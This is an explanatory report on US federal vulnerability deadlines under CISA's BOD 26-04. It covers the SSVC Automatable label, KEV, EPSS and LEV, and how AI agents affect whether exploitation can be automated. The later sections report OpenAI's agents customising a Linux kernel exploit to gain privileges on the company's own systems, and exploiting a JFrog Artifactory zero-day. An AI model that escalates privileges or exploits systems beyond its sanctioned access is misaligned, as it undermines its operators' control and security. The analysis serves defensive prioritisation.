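The two PHP flaws from October, which had attracted hundreds of proofs of concept that didn't work, show that it can be hard to tell whether exploitation is automatable and that the answer can then stop mattering. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. On 21 October, CISA urged everyone to patch. It added the flaws to KEV on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to patch and carry out triage.

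It was not obvious whether these flaws were automatable. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the announcement and millions soon after. Attackers had therefore automated the delivery of their exploits. But on 23 October the security company CrowdStrike said it had seen no attempt succeed. It explained that a reliable exploit has to suit the target's PHP version, application and supporting software, and it thought a universal exploit unlikely. It also warned that attackers could write reliable exploits for set-ups that many servers share.

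An analyst could cite CrowdStrike's first point to answer no, because someone might have to prepare the attack separately for each target. She could cite the second to answer yes, because a program could look for servers with one common set-up and attack only those.

Assuming the impact was total, the disagreement could have changed the deadline for public servers only in the five days before CISA listed the flaws. If the full table had been in force, answering yes to "automatable" on 21 October would have made the patch due on 24 October, before the listing. Answering no would have made it due on 4 November, and the listing would then have brought the deadline forward to 29 October.

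### Who supplies the answer

Most agencies could not investigate every flaw this way. According to the directive, CISA publishes the answers on KEV listing, automation and impact "for every CVE ID" through Vulnrichment and similar services, so each agency only has to work out which of its computers are exposed.

VulnCheck's figures do not match this claim. On the day of the directive, Patrick Garrity wrote in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. Agencies would have to judge automation and impact for the rest themselves. VulnCheck sells competing SSVC answers, which it says cover 90% of CVEs, but CISA's answers are public, so anyone can check Garrity's count.

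Most of the unlabelled flaws probably lack an answer because they are older than CISA's Vulnrichment programme, which started only in May 2024. CISA says in the programme's public repository that it assesses "new and recent CVEs". Its coverage has grown since an earlier VulnCheck count, which found answers for 64,142 flaws.

The 45.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agency will lack an answer. CISA may have labelled nearly all of the flaws in an agency's software if that software is recent, but an agency with many old systems could find that most of its flaws have no label. For unlisted flaws, it would also help to know how soon after an announcement CISA adds the label, because an agency with a three-day deadline has to decide without a label that arrives on the fourth day.

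### How CISA assigns the label

CISA first answers the SSVC questions about the state of exploitation, automation and technical impact for every CVE it processes. It then studies a flaw further if it is automatable, has total technical impact, or has a public proof of concept or known attacks. For these flaws, CISA adds a CVSS score, the type of weakness and the names of the affected products if it has enough information.

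The Automatable answer comes before the fuller analysis and helps determine whether a flaw gets one. A mistaken "no" can give agencies a later patching deadline, and can also leave the flaw without the further study that might have revealed the mistake.

CISA says in the repository that a yes means an attacker "could generally exploit this vulnerability at will", without worrying about any of the four steps or about protections against the exploit. CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* simplifies the question to whether attackers can exploit the flaw at will or need "some setup every time". This version is easy to apply but can mislead, because a program can do the setup. An attack that needs a different file for each target is still automatable if a program can generate the files.

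Three of CISA's example records show how the published answers become deadlines. If each flaw is on a public server and not in KEV, an agency has three days to patch CVE-2024-25522, which is automatable and has total impact. It has 14 days to patch CVE-2024-34974, which is automatable but has partial impact, and CVE-2024-35057, which has total impact but is not automatable. CVE-2024-25522 also had a public proof of concept when CISA assessed it, but this does not affect the deadline under the directive.

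These records give the Automatable answer only as "yes" or "no". A "no" doesn't show which of the four steps CISA thought attackers could not automate, so an agency can't easily tell whether the reason applies to its own computers. Anyone who thinks an answer is wrong can report it in the repository, and CISA says it tries to resolve such reports quickly.

### Deriving the answer from CVSS

VulnCheck covers more flaws than CISA because a program produces its answers. Garrity, in *Helping Enterprises & Governments Adopt Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, gives the rule. It labels a flaw automatable if all five of these conditions hold, and not automatable otherwise:

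1. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network.
2. The attacker needs no account or other privileges.
3. No victim has to do anything, such as open a link.
4. The Attack Complexity is low.
5. The flaw does not involve memory corruption, in which a program misuses its memory.

The first four conditions come from the flaw's CVSS rating. The rule is stricter than Hellsten and colleagues' rule, which has no condition about privileges or memory corruption.

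The fifth condition presumably exists because memory-corruption flaws are often difficult to exploit reliably. It is also the easiest condition to fault, because the Slammer worm spread by itself through a memory-corruption flaw that this rule would classify as not automatable.

The condition could also give the wrong answer for Inkwell. The document posted on 24 March makes the program crash, which often indicates memory corruption. If memory corruption is the cause, the answer under the rule is no, even though an analyst who looked at each of the four steps answered yes. The agency would then have until 4 April, instead of 24 March, to patch its public server, but attackers have a working exploit on 2 April.

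The rule, like Hellsten and colleagues', can also give a mistaken yes for software that companies run only on closed networks. It does not account for a second flaw that attackers might use to reach the first.

VulnCheck's answers match most of CISA's, but under the directive each mismatch can change a legal deadline. If CISA has answered yes and the rule produces a no, an agency relying on the rule would usually follow a later deadline than CISA intended.

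### What to assume without a label

CISA may not have stated whether a flaw is automatable, and the announcement may give too little detail for an agency to judge. CERT/CC would then assume the flaw is automatable, while CISA's SSVC guide could lead an analyst to conclude that it is not. For an unlisted flaw with total impact on a public server, that choice determines whether the agency has three days or 14 to patch it.

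FedRAMP's new rule, "Assume It's Automatable", requires companies that provide cloud services to the government to make the cautious assumption and treat a flaw as automatable unless they have evidence that it is not. FedRAMP notes that this goes further than BOD 26-04.

The rule keeps providers from overlooking a dangerous flaw just because nobody had time to study it. It also creates extra urgent work, since many of the flaws they treat as automatable will turn out not to be. FedRAMP reduces this work by letting a provider protect a system in other ways, so that the flaw is no longer automatable or nobody can reach it from the internet. The flaw may then not need a full fix. For Inkwell, a provider might turn off document uploads until it can install the patch.

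### Whether agencies can patch in three days

CISA tested the new deadlines on the vulnerabilities at one large civilian agency, which it did not name. Butera told reporters that 1% of them would have to be patched within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Federal News Network and CyberScoop both make clear that these figures describe only that agency, although AFCEA's report presents them as figures for all federal agencies.

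The 60% figure depends heavily on the Automatable answer. A vulnerability can wait for the next upgrade only if it is unlisted, is not automatable, and is on a computer that is not publicly exposed, so the Automatable answer must have been "no" for more than 60% of the agency's vulnerabilities. If the agency had instead assumed "yes" wherever CISA had no answer, some of these would have moved to the 60-day deadline. The number would depend on how many of the agency's vulnerabilities CISA had not labelled.

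Beardsley, now at the security company runZero, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to a three-day deadline, and he expects such deadlines to be frequent. Frequent deadlines are compatible with CISA's figure of 1%. If an agency had 500,000 vulnerabilities to fix, counting each flaw once for every computer it affects, 1% would be 5,000 urgent fixes. And if one flaw a week qualified, the agency's staff would be under a three-day deadline nearly half the time, even if such flaws were a tiny share of the total.

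Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to a Verizon report cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. The officials reasonably use these figures to argue that defenders need to prioritise, but the figures also show that a three-day deadline is far shorter than normal practice. They cover organisations in general, so federal agencies, whose deadlines have typically averaged two to three weeks, may do better.

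For flaws that require triage, installing the patch is only part of the job. Inside Privacy summarises the schedule in CISA's guidance, which starts when CISA adds the flaw to KEV:

| Hours after the listing | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Work out whether the flaw requires triage, and if so, call in the response team |
| 2–24 | Save evidence that would vanish when a computer is switched off, then install the patch |
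| 6–24 | Start isolating the affected systems |
| 24–48 | Start looking through the evidence for signs of an intruder |
| 48–72 | Write a report on the findings and recommend what to do next |

The order matters, because an agency that patches and restarts a server first may destroy the evidence. When the deadline runs from a Friday to a Monday, as it did for Ivanti, an agency that learns of the listing on Friday evening has to do all of this over the weekend.

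*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The alert points out that a three-day deadline assumes a patch already exists. It also warns that information about whether attackers can automate exploitation may be incomplete or hard to verify. The gaps in Vulnrichment support this concern. CISA asks agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty with a particular patch.

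Butera replied that CISA had discussed the deadlines with a few agencies beforehand and had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet it. He added that they had 180 days to prepare, that CISA could help with triage, and that deferring low-risk flaws would free up time. The last argument is the strongest if the 60% figure holds for other agencies, but extra time does not remove every obstacle to an urgent patch. Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, told ITPro that agencies could meet the PHP deadline "with the right resources", but that the hardest part would be old versions of PHP and the software that depends on them. An agency may have to rebuild an application before it can install the patch, and three days may not be enough for that, however many people are free to help.

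The deadlines from October and November don't show how many agencies complied, and IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) describes two obstacles to finding out. CISA tracks agencies' progress on a dashboard that has relied on the agencies to update it, and many agencies have blocked the addresses from which CISA scans their systems. The directive orders agencies to automate their reports and unblock the addresses immediately.

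Cloud providers have a stronger incentive to comply, because FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service not following its rules after 7 March 2027. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. The directive also called for CISA to send senior officials a status report by the end of each fiscal year. If CISA keeps to that schedule, its first report on a period with the whole table in force will be due by the end of September 2027.

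## Forecasting exploitation from recorded attacks

An Automatable label depends on an analyst's judgement of what attackers could do. Defenders can also use records of past attacks. Some organisations publish lists of exploited flaws, while others use these records to estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited.

Only some of these schemes, which are often cited together, are governmental. CISA runs KEV, the catalogue that helps set federal deadlines. The standards institute NIST has proposed a formula called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes from industry. A company generates its scores and FIRST, an industry body for incident response teams, publishes them, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*.

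| Scheme | Who is behind it | What it provides for a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| KEV | CISA, a US government agency | Whether CISA has confirmed exploitation |
| LEV | NIST, a US government institute (a proposal) | The estimated probability that somebody has already observed exploitation |
| EPSS | FIRST and Empirical Security, an industry body and a company | The estimated probability that somebody will observe exploitation in the next 30 days |
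| VulnCheck KEV | VulnCheck, a company | Whether VulnCheck has evidence of exploitation |

### How CISA decides what to list

Under the criteria CISA published with BOD 22-01, a flaw needed a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a patch, to enter the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Beardsley adds in *KEVology* that the flaw must matter to US federal civilian interests, which include critical infrastructure and some allied systems. A public proof of concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for listing.

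CISA gets most of its evidence from security companies, researchers and other governments, and discusses it with whoever reported the exploitation. It trusts a software maker's advisory, but checks the original sources behind news reports and does not list a flaw if it doubts those sources. This caution is reasonable because each listing obliges more than a hundred agencies to act.

It also keeps the list short. KEV had 1,488 entries in January 2026. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found that about 94% of vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of exploitation were not in the catalogue. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in real vulnerable systems it had put online to record such attacks. CISA had listed only 12 of these flaws, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck sells a competing service,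 but Beardsley, who used to run KEV, agrees that many exploited flaws never appear there.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Beardsley gives the example of CVE-2022-21894, a Windows flaw that attackers have exploited but that has no straightforward remedy, and CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows.

CISA adds a flaw to KEV only once it has evidence of an attack, so a listing cannot give warning of the first attack. CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of getting the evidence, but the evidence may arrive long after the attack. For Inkwell, the earliest possible listing comes after 9 April. A listing still helps companies that attackers have not yet reached, but an automated attack as fast as the Slammer worm would leave few such companies.

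### What an EPSS score predicts

The first version of EPSS, from 2021, was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), it estimated the probability that somebody would observe exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. Later versions use machine learning, cover the next 30 days, and produce new scores every day.

Each CVE gets a probability and a percentile, which are easy to confuse. Beardsley looked at a group of exploited flaws in mobile devices and found a median probability of about 2% and a median percentile of about 83. The typical flaw in the group therefore scored higher than about 83% of all CVEs but had only about a 2% chance of observed exploitation in the next month.

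EPSS also defines "exploitation" broadly, as any attempt that the participating security companies detect, even if the target is not vulnerable. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports such attempts for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, about eight times as many as KEV had listed in total by January 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from this looser definition and CISA's narrower scope.

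Attacks that target a few people are less likely to show up in this data. When Beardsley checked the EPSS scores of all KEV entries in January 2026, 37% were above 0.9, but 24% were below 0.1. The ten lowest scores were all for flaws in Apple products. Beardsley notes that attacks on iPhones usually target particular people, such as journalists and activists. EPSS is therefore better at predicting the widespread attacks that automation makes possible than at predicting targeted attacks.

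### The inputs

The inputs include whether attackers can exploit a flaw remotely, whether it lets them run code, what type of weakness it is and whether anyone has published exploit code. Version 4 added mentions of the flaw on hundreds of websites, reports from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and the list of flaws that Shodan scans for.

FIRST deliberately leaves the record of past exploitation out of its model's inputs. When the designers tried including it, the model relied on it so heavily that any flaw without a recorded attack got a low score, so they use recorded attacks only as the outcome the model learns to predict. FIRST advises anyone with evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw to follow that evidence instead of the score.

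Some information about past attacks seems to affect EPSS scores anyway. Beardsley reports that a flaw's score tends to rise when CISA adds the flaw to KEV, when a working exploit for it appears in Metasploit, or when a test for it appears in Nuclei, another widely used tool. The listing may therefore partly explain many of the high scores he found for KEV entries. To check whether EPSS predicted those attacks, a researcher would need the scores from before CISA listed the flaws.

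### How the designers test it

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes a test that imitates forecasting. The designers train the model on 12 months of data and then compare its predictions with attacks in the following two months. They record when each piece of information became available, so they can avoid giving the model facts that nobody knew at the time.

Jacobs compares EPSS version 4 with the common rule of patching every flaw that has a CVSS score of 7 or higher. He chose the EPSS cut-off so that both rules would cover about the same share of the attacked flaws.

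| Rule | Share of all flaws to patch | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of patched flaws that were attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | about the same | 47% |

Out of every 1,000 flaws, a company following the CVSS rule would patch 507, including about 30 that attackers later target. With EPSS, it would patch 60, including about 28 that attackers later target. Jacobs helped create EPSS, and CVSS was never meant to predict attacks, so EPSS could be expected to do better in this comparison. But EPSS requires so much less patching that a company choosing between the two rules should use it.

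The test's more important weakness for AI is that it only measures how well the model works when the next two months resemble the previous year. A model could pass easily just before AI agents made exploits much easier to write, and forecast poorly afterwards.

### The 23% improvement in version 5

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* claims that version 5, released on 15 June 2026, is 23% better than version 4. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, a ratio of about 1.23. The company both built and tested the model, so the result is not independent.

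A model scores higher on this measure when it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one about 0.025. These values are consistent with average precision, a standard measure, though the company describes its measure without naming it.

Suppose a model ranks five flaws, and attackers exploit the ones it ranked first and third. Going down the ranking, the share of flaws exploited so far is 1/1 at the first flaw and 2/3 at the third. Average precision is the mean of these two shares, about 0.83. If the model had ranked the exploited flaws fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.33.

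The 23% and 0.633 figures depend only on how EPSS ranks vulnerabilities. They do not mean that version 5 catches 23% more attacks or is right 63% of the time. They also do not show whether the probabilities are accurate, because halving every EPSS score would leave the ranking unchanged. Empirical Security says it improved the accuracy of the probabilities too, but the 23% figure is not evidence of that.

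### What happens when exploits get cheaper

Empirical Security says in *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model* (2026) that it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", meaning the flood of new vulnerabilities expected from AI. But none of the inputs that Jacobs and Empirical Security describe represents Automatable or an AI agent's ability to write the exploit. The closest inputs are remote exploitability and published exploit code, which version 5 is better at detecting.

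EPSS scores can rise within days when people publish exploits written with AI. If attackers keep such exploits private, the model's inputs may not change, and the scores will be too low until sensors detect the attacks and the designers retrain the model on them.

Suppose attackers have exploited 2% of flaws of a certain kind in any 30-day period, and AI suddenly raises this to 6%. Three months later, a model trained on the last 12 months would have nine months of old data and three of new. The average rate in that data is (9 × 2% + 3 × 6%) / 12, or 3%, half the true rate. The real delay could be longer than three months, because versions 4 and 5 came out 15 months apart.

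The ranking could mislead companies if AI helps most with flaws that were too hard to exploit before, because those flaws would have low scores from when attackers ignored them. If AI instead raised the risk of every flaw equally, the ranking would still be right, and a company that patches the highest-ranked flaws first would be little worse off.

VulnCheck's records for the first half of 2026 show little sign of a surge in exploitation. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while published CVEs rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often appears late, so these numbers may grow.

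### Proofs of concept that do not work

AI also makes the evidence less reliable, as the non-working proofs of concept for the PHP flaws showed. Ryan Dewhurst, head of the exploitation-tracking service KEVIntel, explains in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* that people create such proofs of concept by giving a language model the few public details of a flaw.

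Exploit code that doesn't work can still look like a real attack when somebody runs it against a sensor, because it often targets the right software and the right part of it. KEVIntel's staff faced this problem with CVE-2026-25089, a flaw in a Fortinet security product. They try to reproduce an attack in a laboratory before they count it as exploitation.

A fake proof of concept could affect EPSS in two ways. It may raise a flaw's score if the software that searches for published exploits misclassifies it as real. Attempts to use it may also count as exploitation in the training data, since EPSS does not require an attempt to succeed. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the size of either effect.

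KEV is better protected against unsupported entries because CISA checks the evidence for each one. For other sources, Dewhurst ranks incident reports as the most convincing evidence, followed by confirmed attacks on sensors, internet-wide scanning and finally talk of a proof of concept. He says people often trust such talk too much. Code in an established tool such as Metasploit is more reliable because experts review it.

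### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

LEV estimates whether exploitation has already happened. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, calculate it from a flaw's old EPSS scores. They divide the time since the first score into 30-day periods and take the score from the start of each one. If these scores are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

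Each bracket is the probability that nobody observed exploitation in that period, assuming nobody had observed it earlier. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that nobody observed exploitation in any period. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion to its length.

If a flaw had a score of 0.10 in three successive periods, the probability of no observed exploitation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so LEV is at least 0.271, or about 27%. If another 15 days pass and the score is still 0.10, that partial period counts as 0.05, and LEV rises to 1 − 0.729 × 0.95, or about 31%.

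Small scores can add up to a large probability. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress add-on, scored no higher than 0.16 in any of the 20 periods that Mell and Spring used, but its LEV was 0.70. An administrator who finds this flaw unpatched on an old server should consider looking for signs of an intruder, even if the flaw is not in KEV.

Mell and Spring call the result a minimum because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. It is a minimum only if the scores are not too high for other reasons, and errors in the scores add up across periods. Twelve periods at 0.10 give a LEV of 72%, but if the right score was 0.05 throughout, the LEV should have been 46%.

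This problem appears to affect older flaws. The LEV values implied that 1.5% of CVEs published since version 3 of EPSS came out in March 2023 had been exploited. For all CVEs, they implied 14.6%, although an earlier study had found that only about 5% were exploited. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the older data has more errors, and they used only version 3 scores for their main results.

Mell and Spring also say that LEV's margin of error is unknown, because no suitable public data exists to test it against, and that it cannot replace KEV. Even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would include no more than 60% of the KEV entries. LEV is more useful for finding candidates that CISA may have missed. Several hundred flaws had a LEV of almost 1.0, and many were not in the catalogues they checked.

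None of this would help Inkwell's administrator on 21 March. LEV needs a history of scores, which a new flaw doesn't have. EPSS may not help much either, since the score of CVE-2023-1730 stayed near zero for its first three periods.

### Whether Automatable predicts attacks

The Automatable label is available before any attacks are recorded, so it would be useful to know whether it predicts which flaws attackers will exploit. Tenable analysed more than 154,000 CVEs in CISA's Vulnrichment data and found that 61% of the actively exploited ones were labelled not automatable. It concluded that most real-world exploitation is targeted rather than mass-automated.

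That conclusion does not follow, because Tenable counted flaws, not attacks. A single automatable flaw can account for millions of attempts, as the PHP flaws did in October.

The 61% also does not show that the label is a poor predictor, because that depends on how common each answer is among all CVEs. If 39% of all CVEs were labelled automatable, the same share as among the exploited ones, the label would not help defenders predict exploitation. If the share among all CVEs were lower, a yes would indicate a higher risk.

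Tenable does not directly give the share of CVEs that are automatable, but it can be estimated from another of its figures. Tenable says that removing a computer from public exposure can move 76.7% of CVEs to the "deferral tier". If this means the "next upgrade" deadline in BOD 26-04, that tier covers only flaws that are not automatable and not in KEV. Very few CVEs are in KEV, so about 77% of all CVEs would be not automatable and about 23% would be automatable.

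Older data supports this estimate. In *Do We Need Yet Another Vulnerability Scoring System?*, Edwards applied CISA's decisions to about 20,000 Vulnrichment CVEs in 2024, assuming that every affected system was essential. Under that assumption, CISA's 2022 decision tree puts every automatable flaw in one of the two most urgent categories, Attend or Act. Those two categories contained 22.4% of the CVEs, so at most that share could have been automatable.

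The table shows what a share of 23% would mean for 10,000 CVEs if attackers had exploited 100 of them.

| Label | CVEs | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable | 2,300 | 39 | 1.7% |
| Not automatable | 7,700 | 61 | 0.8% |

On this estimate, attackers exploit automatable flaws about twice as often as other flaws. The label therefore helps somewhat in predicting risk, but a defender who patched only automatable flaws would leave most of the exploited ones unpatched.

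Even the twofold difference may exaggerate how well the label predicts attacks. CISA only began publishing labels in 2024, so it probably labelled many older flaws after attackers had exploited them, and analysts who know about an attack may be more likely to label the flaw automatable. The label may also add little to CVSS. Edwards found that attackers could exploit 95% of the flaws labelled automatable over a network, without privileges or any action by a victim. A fair test would use the labels as they stood before any attack and compare flaws with similar CVSS ratings.

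A flaw can also be correctly rated automatable even if no one ever attacks it. Tenable found more than 4,400 flaws outside KEV that are automatable, give an attacker total control and have a public proof of concept. If 39% of KEV's roughly 1,500 entries are automatable, that is about 600 flaws. Even if all 600 also met the other two criteria, only about one in eight of the flaws that meet all three would be in KEV. BOD 26-04 will still give agencies three days to patch any of the rest that are on a public server.

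## What AI agents change in the automatable answer

The Automatable question got its present name in 2021, before AI agents could write useful exploits. CERT/CC's decision table for BOD 26-04 still uses version 2.0.0 of the question, whose wording contains nothing about AI.

Neither CERT/CC nor CISA appears to have said publicly whether an AI agent's work counts as automation when an analyst answers this question. It is less clear whether FIRST, which maintains CVSS, has done so for the CVSS version. The nearest official texts deal with other matters. CISA's bulletin on the directive warns that AI may leave defenders less time after a patch comes out. That is a reason to act faster, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between yes and no. CERT/CC has a decision table for AI agents, but it appears to rate the damage if an attacker compromises one. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue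 of CVE identifiers, recommends having a language model attempt the SSVC analysis, but this doesn't change what the answer means.

Analysts therefore have to work out for themselves how AI changes the answer. They can start with CERT/CC's four reasons for answering no, because agents weaken some of these much more than others.

### Which reasons for "no" still hold

Agents make the biggest difference to weaponization. CERT/CC's reason for answering no at this step is that preparing the attack "may require human direction for each target", but an agent can now supply some of that direction. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* quotes OpenAI's account of agents that obtained an existing exploit and "customized it to succeed on their underlying machine" without a person telling them how. However, the agents were already running on the machine they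 attacked and could inspect it directly. An attacker outside a company's network sees much less of the target, so this case is weaker evidence about remote attacks.

CrowdStrike doubted that one exploit for the PHP flaws of October 2026 could work everywhere, because servers are set up so differently. If a person has to adapt the exploit to each server, the automatable answer is no, but that reason no longer applies if an agent can adapt it.

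Agents have also weakened CERT/CC's reason for answering no at the exploitation step, which is that default protections make an exploit unreliable. GPT-6 Astra could exploit 39% of a set of recent V8 flaws to run its own code with the normal defences on, and OpenAI's agents wrote 948 kernel exploits that worked on machines with standard protections. But an exploit that gets past the protections on a test machine may fail on machines with different settings. An analyst should now treat a default protection as a weaker reason for a no than it was in 2021, and look for evidence that somebody has tried the exploit on several configurations.

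The same results cast doubt on VulnCheck's rule that a memory-corruption flaw is never automatable. Many of the V8 and kernel flaws that agents have exploited involve memory corruption.

Reconnaissance is different, because even a skilled agent can't scan a network it can't reach. If companies run Inkwell only on closed office networks, an agent's scan fails just as a script's does. An agent can help when the obstacle is tedious reading. It could go through job adverts and customer lists to work out which companies use Inkwell, replacing the telephone calls that would slow a human attacker down. The attacker would then have the companies' names but no route to their servers.

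Agents also affect delivery much less. A firewall blocks a channel for agents too, so an agent has to find another way in, perhaps through a second flaw. CERT/CC's chaining rule already allows for this, but if agents become good at finding such combinations, analysts will have to consider many more of them.

Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, argue that BOD 26-04 ignores chains of flaws because it sets a deadline for one CVE at a time. In their example, an attacker could combine a flaw in a web server open to the internet with a Windows flaw inside the network. Neither is in KEV, and they say both would be deferred. According to the directive's table, they are only partly right. No flaw on an exposed computer can wait for the next upgrade, so the web server flaw would be due within 60 days, or within three if it is automatable and has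 total impact. The Windows flaw could wait, unless the analyst considered the chain and answered yes to automatable. Verma and Hindman work for Securin, which sells a product that analyzes chains, but their example does show that a flaw's deadline can depend on whether the analyst thought of the other flaw.

### A fixed program or an agent that adapts

If agents can adapt an attack to each target, whether some flaws count as automatable depends on what "reliably automate" means. It could mean that an attacker can run one finished program, such as the Slammer worm, against every target. It could also include using an agent that prepares a different attack for each target without human help.

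CERT/CC's text partly supports the broader meaning. It describes human direction as the obstacle, and an agent's direction isn't human. The definition also doesn't require the attack to be the same each time.

CERT/CC asks the analyst to sketch how each step would work, and suggests that convincing pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary words) would be enough. A line such as "the agent works out the rest" is not convincing, because an analyst who accepted it could justify a yes at the weaponization step for almost any flaw without learning anything about that flaw.

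The "reliably" requirement is also harder to meet with an agent. A fixed program that breaks into one standard Inkwell server will usually break into an identical one, but an agent may fail on the second server because it does not take the same steps every time.

Cost and speed also differ. Suppose every Inkwell server needs its own version of the exploit, and an agent spends an hour and $20 on each server and succeeds on 40% of them. Attacking 1,000 servers would cost $20,000 and produce 400 break-ins, at $50 each. Fifty copies of the agent running at once would finish in 20 hours. A person attacking three servers a day would need about 11 months, while a fixed program would need minutes and cost almost nothing.

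Even a small company is worth attacking if each break-in costs $50, and a "yes" answer is meant to indicate this risk. An attacker who had to spend $5,000 each time would pick rich targets, much as a human intruder does. The broader meaning of "automatable" is therefore better when adaptation is cheap, but an analyst who uses it has to state the expected cost of adaptation.

Nobody seems to have published what it costs for an agent to adapt a finished exploit to another target. OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel cost about $1,280 per flaw, but the agents had to find each flaw and write the exploit from scratch. Adapting a finished exploit should be much cheaper. The main benchmarks do not measure this cost because they stop at a single target.

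The analyst also has to decide which agents to consider. CERT/CC says the answer should reflect plausible scenarios "at the time of the analysis", so a model that might exist next year doesn't justify answering yes today. Success by a model that only approved security staff can use is a weak reason to answer yes, since most attackers would have to steal the model or get around its safeguards. Success by an openly available model such as GLM-5.3 is a much stronger reason, because anyone can run the model and its developer cannot withdraw it.

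### The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used

A flaw can remain "not automatable" even after AI agents have exploited it. CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the Linux kernel, became public on 4 July 2026. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used an exploit for it, which they had customised for their machine, to gain extra privileges on one of the company's own systems. SecurityWeek describes this event as unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in.

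CISA added the flaw to KEV on 27 August, 39 days after the event and in the same week that OpenAI published its account. SecurityWeek knew of no other reports that anyone had exploited it in real attacks, so CISA may have listed it solely because OpenAI's agents exploited it against OpenAI.

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-53362 (GCVE-0-2026-53362)* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes CISA's Vulnrichment label. The label lists exploitation as "active", technical impact as "total" and Automatable as "no". CISA recorded these values within hours of the KEV listing, so its analysts presumably knew about the agents. The label had not changed by the end of November.

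CISA did not publish a reason for answering "no", but the same record suggests one. The Linux developers' CVSS rating lists local access and an ordinary account as requirements for an attack. As with Lantern, a program on the internet can't find the vulnerable machines or deliver the exploit to them. OpenAI's agents didn't have to do either, because OpenAI was already running them on a vulnerable machine. They automated weaponization and exploitation, but "no" is still the correct answer under either meaning of "reliably automate".

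VulnCheck's rule gives the same answer because the attack does not work over a network, it requires an account, and the flaw involves memory corruption. Better AI agents may make memory corruption irrelevant, but the other two reasons would remain.

An Automatable answer of "no" is less reassuring for a company that runs AI agents on its own servers, because those agents already have the access that an outside attacker lacks. Neither the Automatable answer nor the directive's exposure factor accounts for that access.

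### What the three-day deadline shows

CISA gave agencies three days from the listing, until 30 August, to patch the kernel flaw and carry out triage. Someone who saw only that deadline might conclude that CISA considered the flaw automatable, because five of the 16 combinations in the directive's table lead to a three-day deadline and four of those five require a "yes" to the automatable question.

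The exception is a listed flaw with total impact on a publicly exposed computer, which agencies must patch within three days, with triage, even if it is not automatable. Only this combination fits both the label and the date, so CISA must have assumed an exposed computer, although it tells agencies in the KEV entry to check each computer's exposure themselves. For a computer that outsiders cannot reach, agencies would have 14 days under the same label, until 10 September.

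AI shortened the deadline through the KEV listing. Without the listing, the full table would give an agency 14 days to patch an exposed computer and let it leave any other until the next upgrade. Verma and Hindman point out that a public proof of concept is no longer a separate factor in the decision and matters only as a hint about Automatable. So if the agents had only published a working exploit, and the Automatable answer had stayed no, the deadline would not have changed.

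*U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the deadlines to BOD 22-01, which CISA had revoked in June, and does not mention that exposure matters. It does usefully report that a flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud, which an attacker can exploit without logging in, got the same deadline as the kernel flaw, which requires an account on the machine.

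### A flaw that the agents found themselves

On the same day, CISA also listed CVE-2026-66384, a flaw in JFrog Artifactory, which companies use to store software components. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's models had discovered the flaw and exploited it as a zero-day. The flaw did not get a public CVE record until 12 August.

This flaw is also labelled not automatable, probably because, as Paganini reports, an attacker has to be logged in and the server has to be set up in a particular way. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* shows that CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as partial, and agencies had 14 days, until 10 September, to patch it.

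The table applies the directive to both flaws, counting from 27 August.

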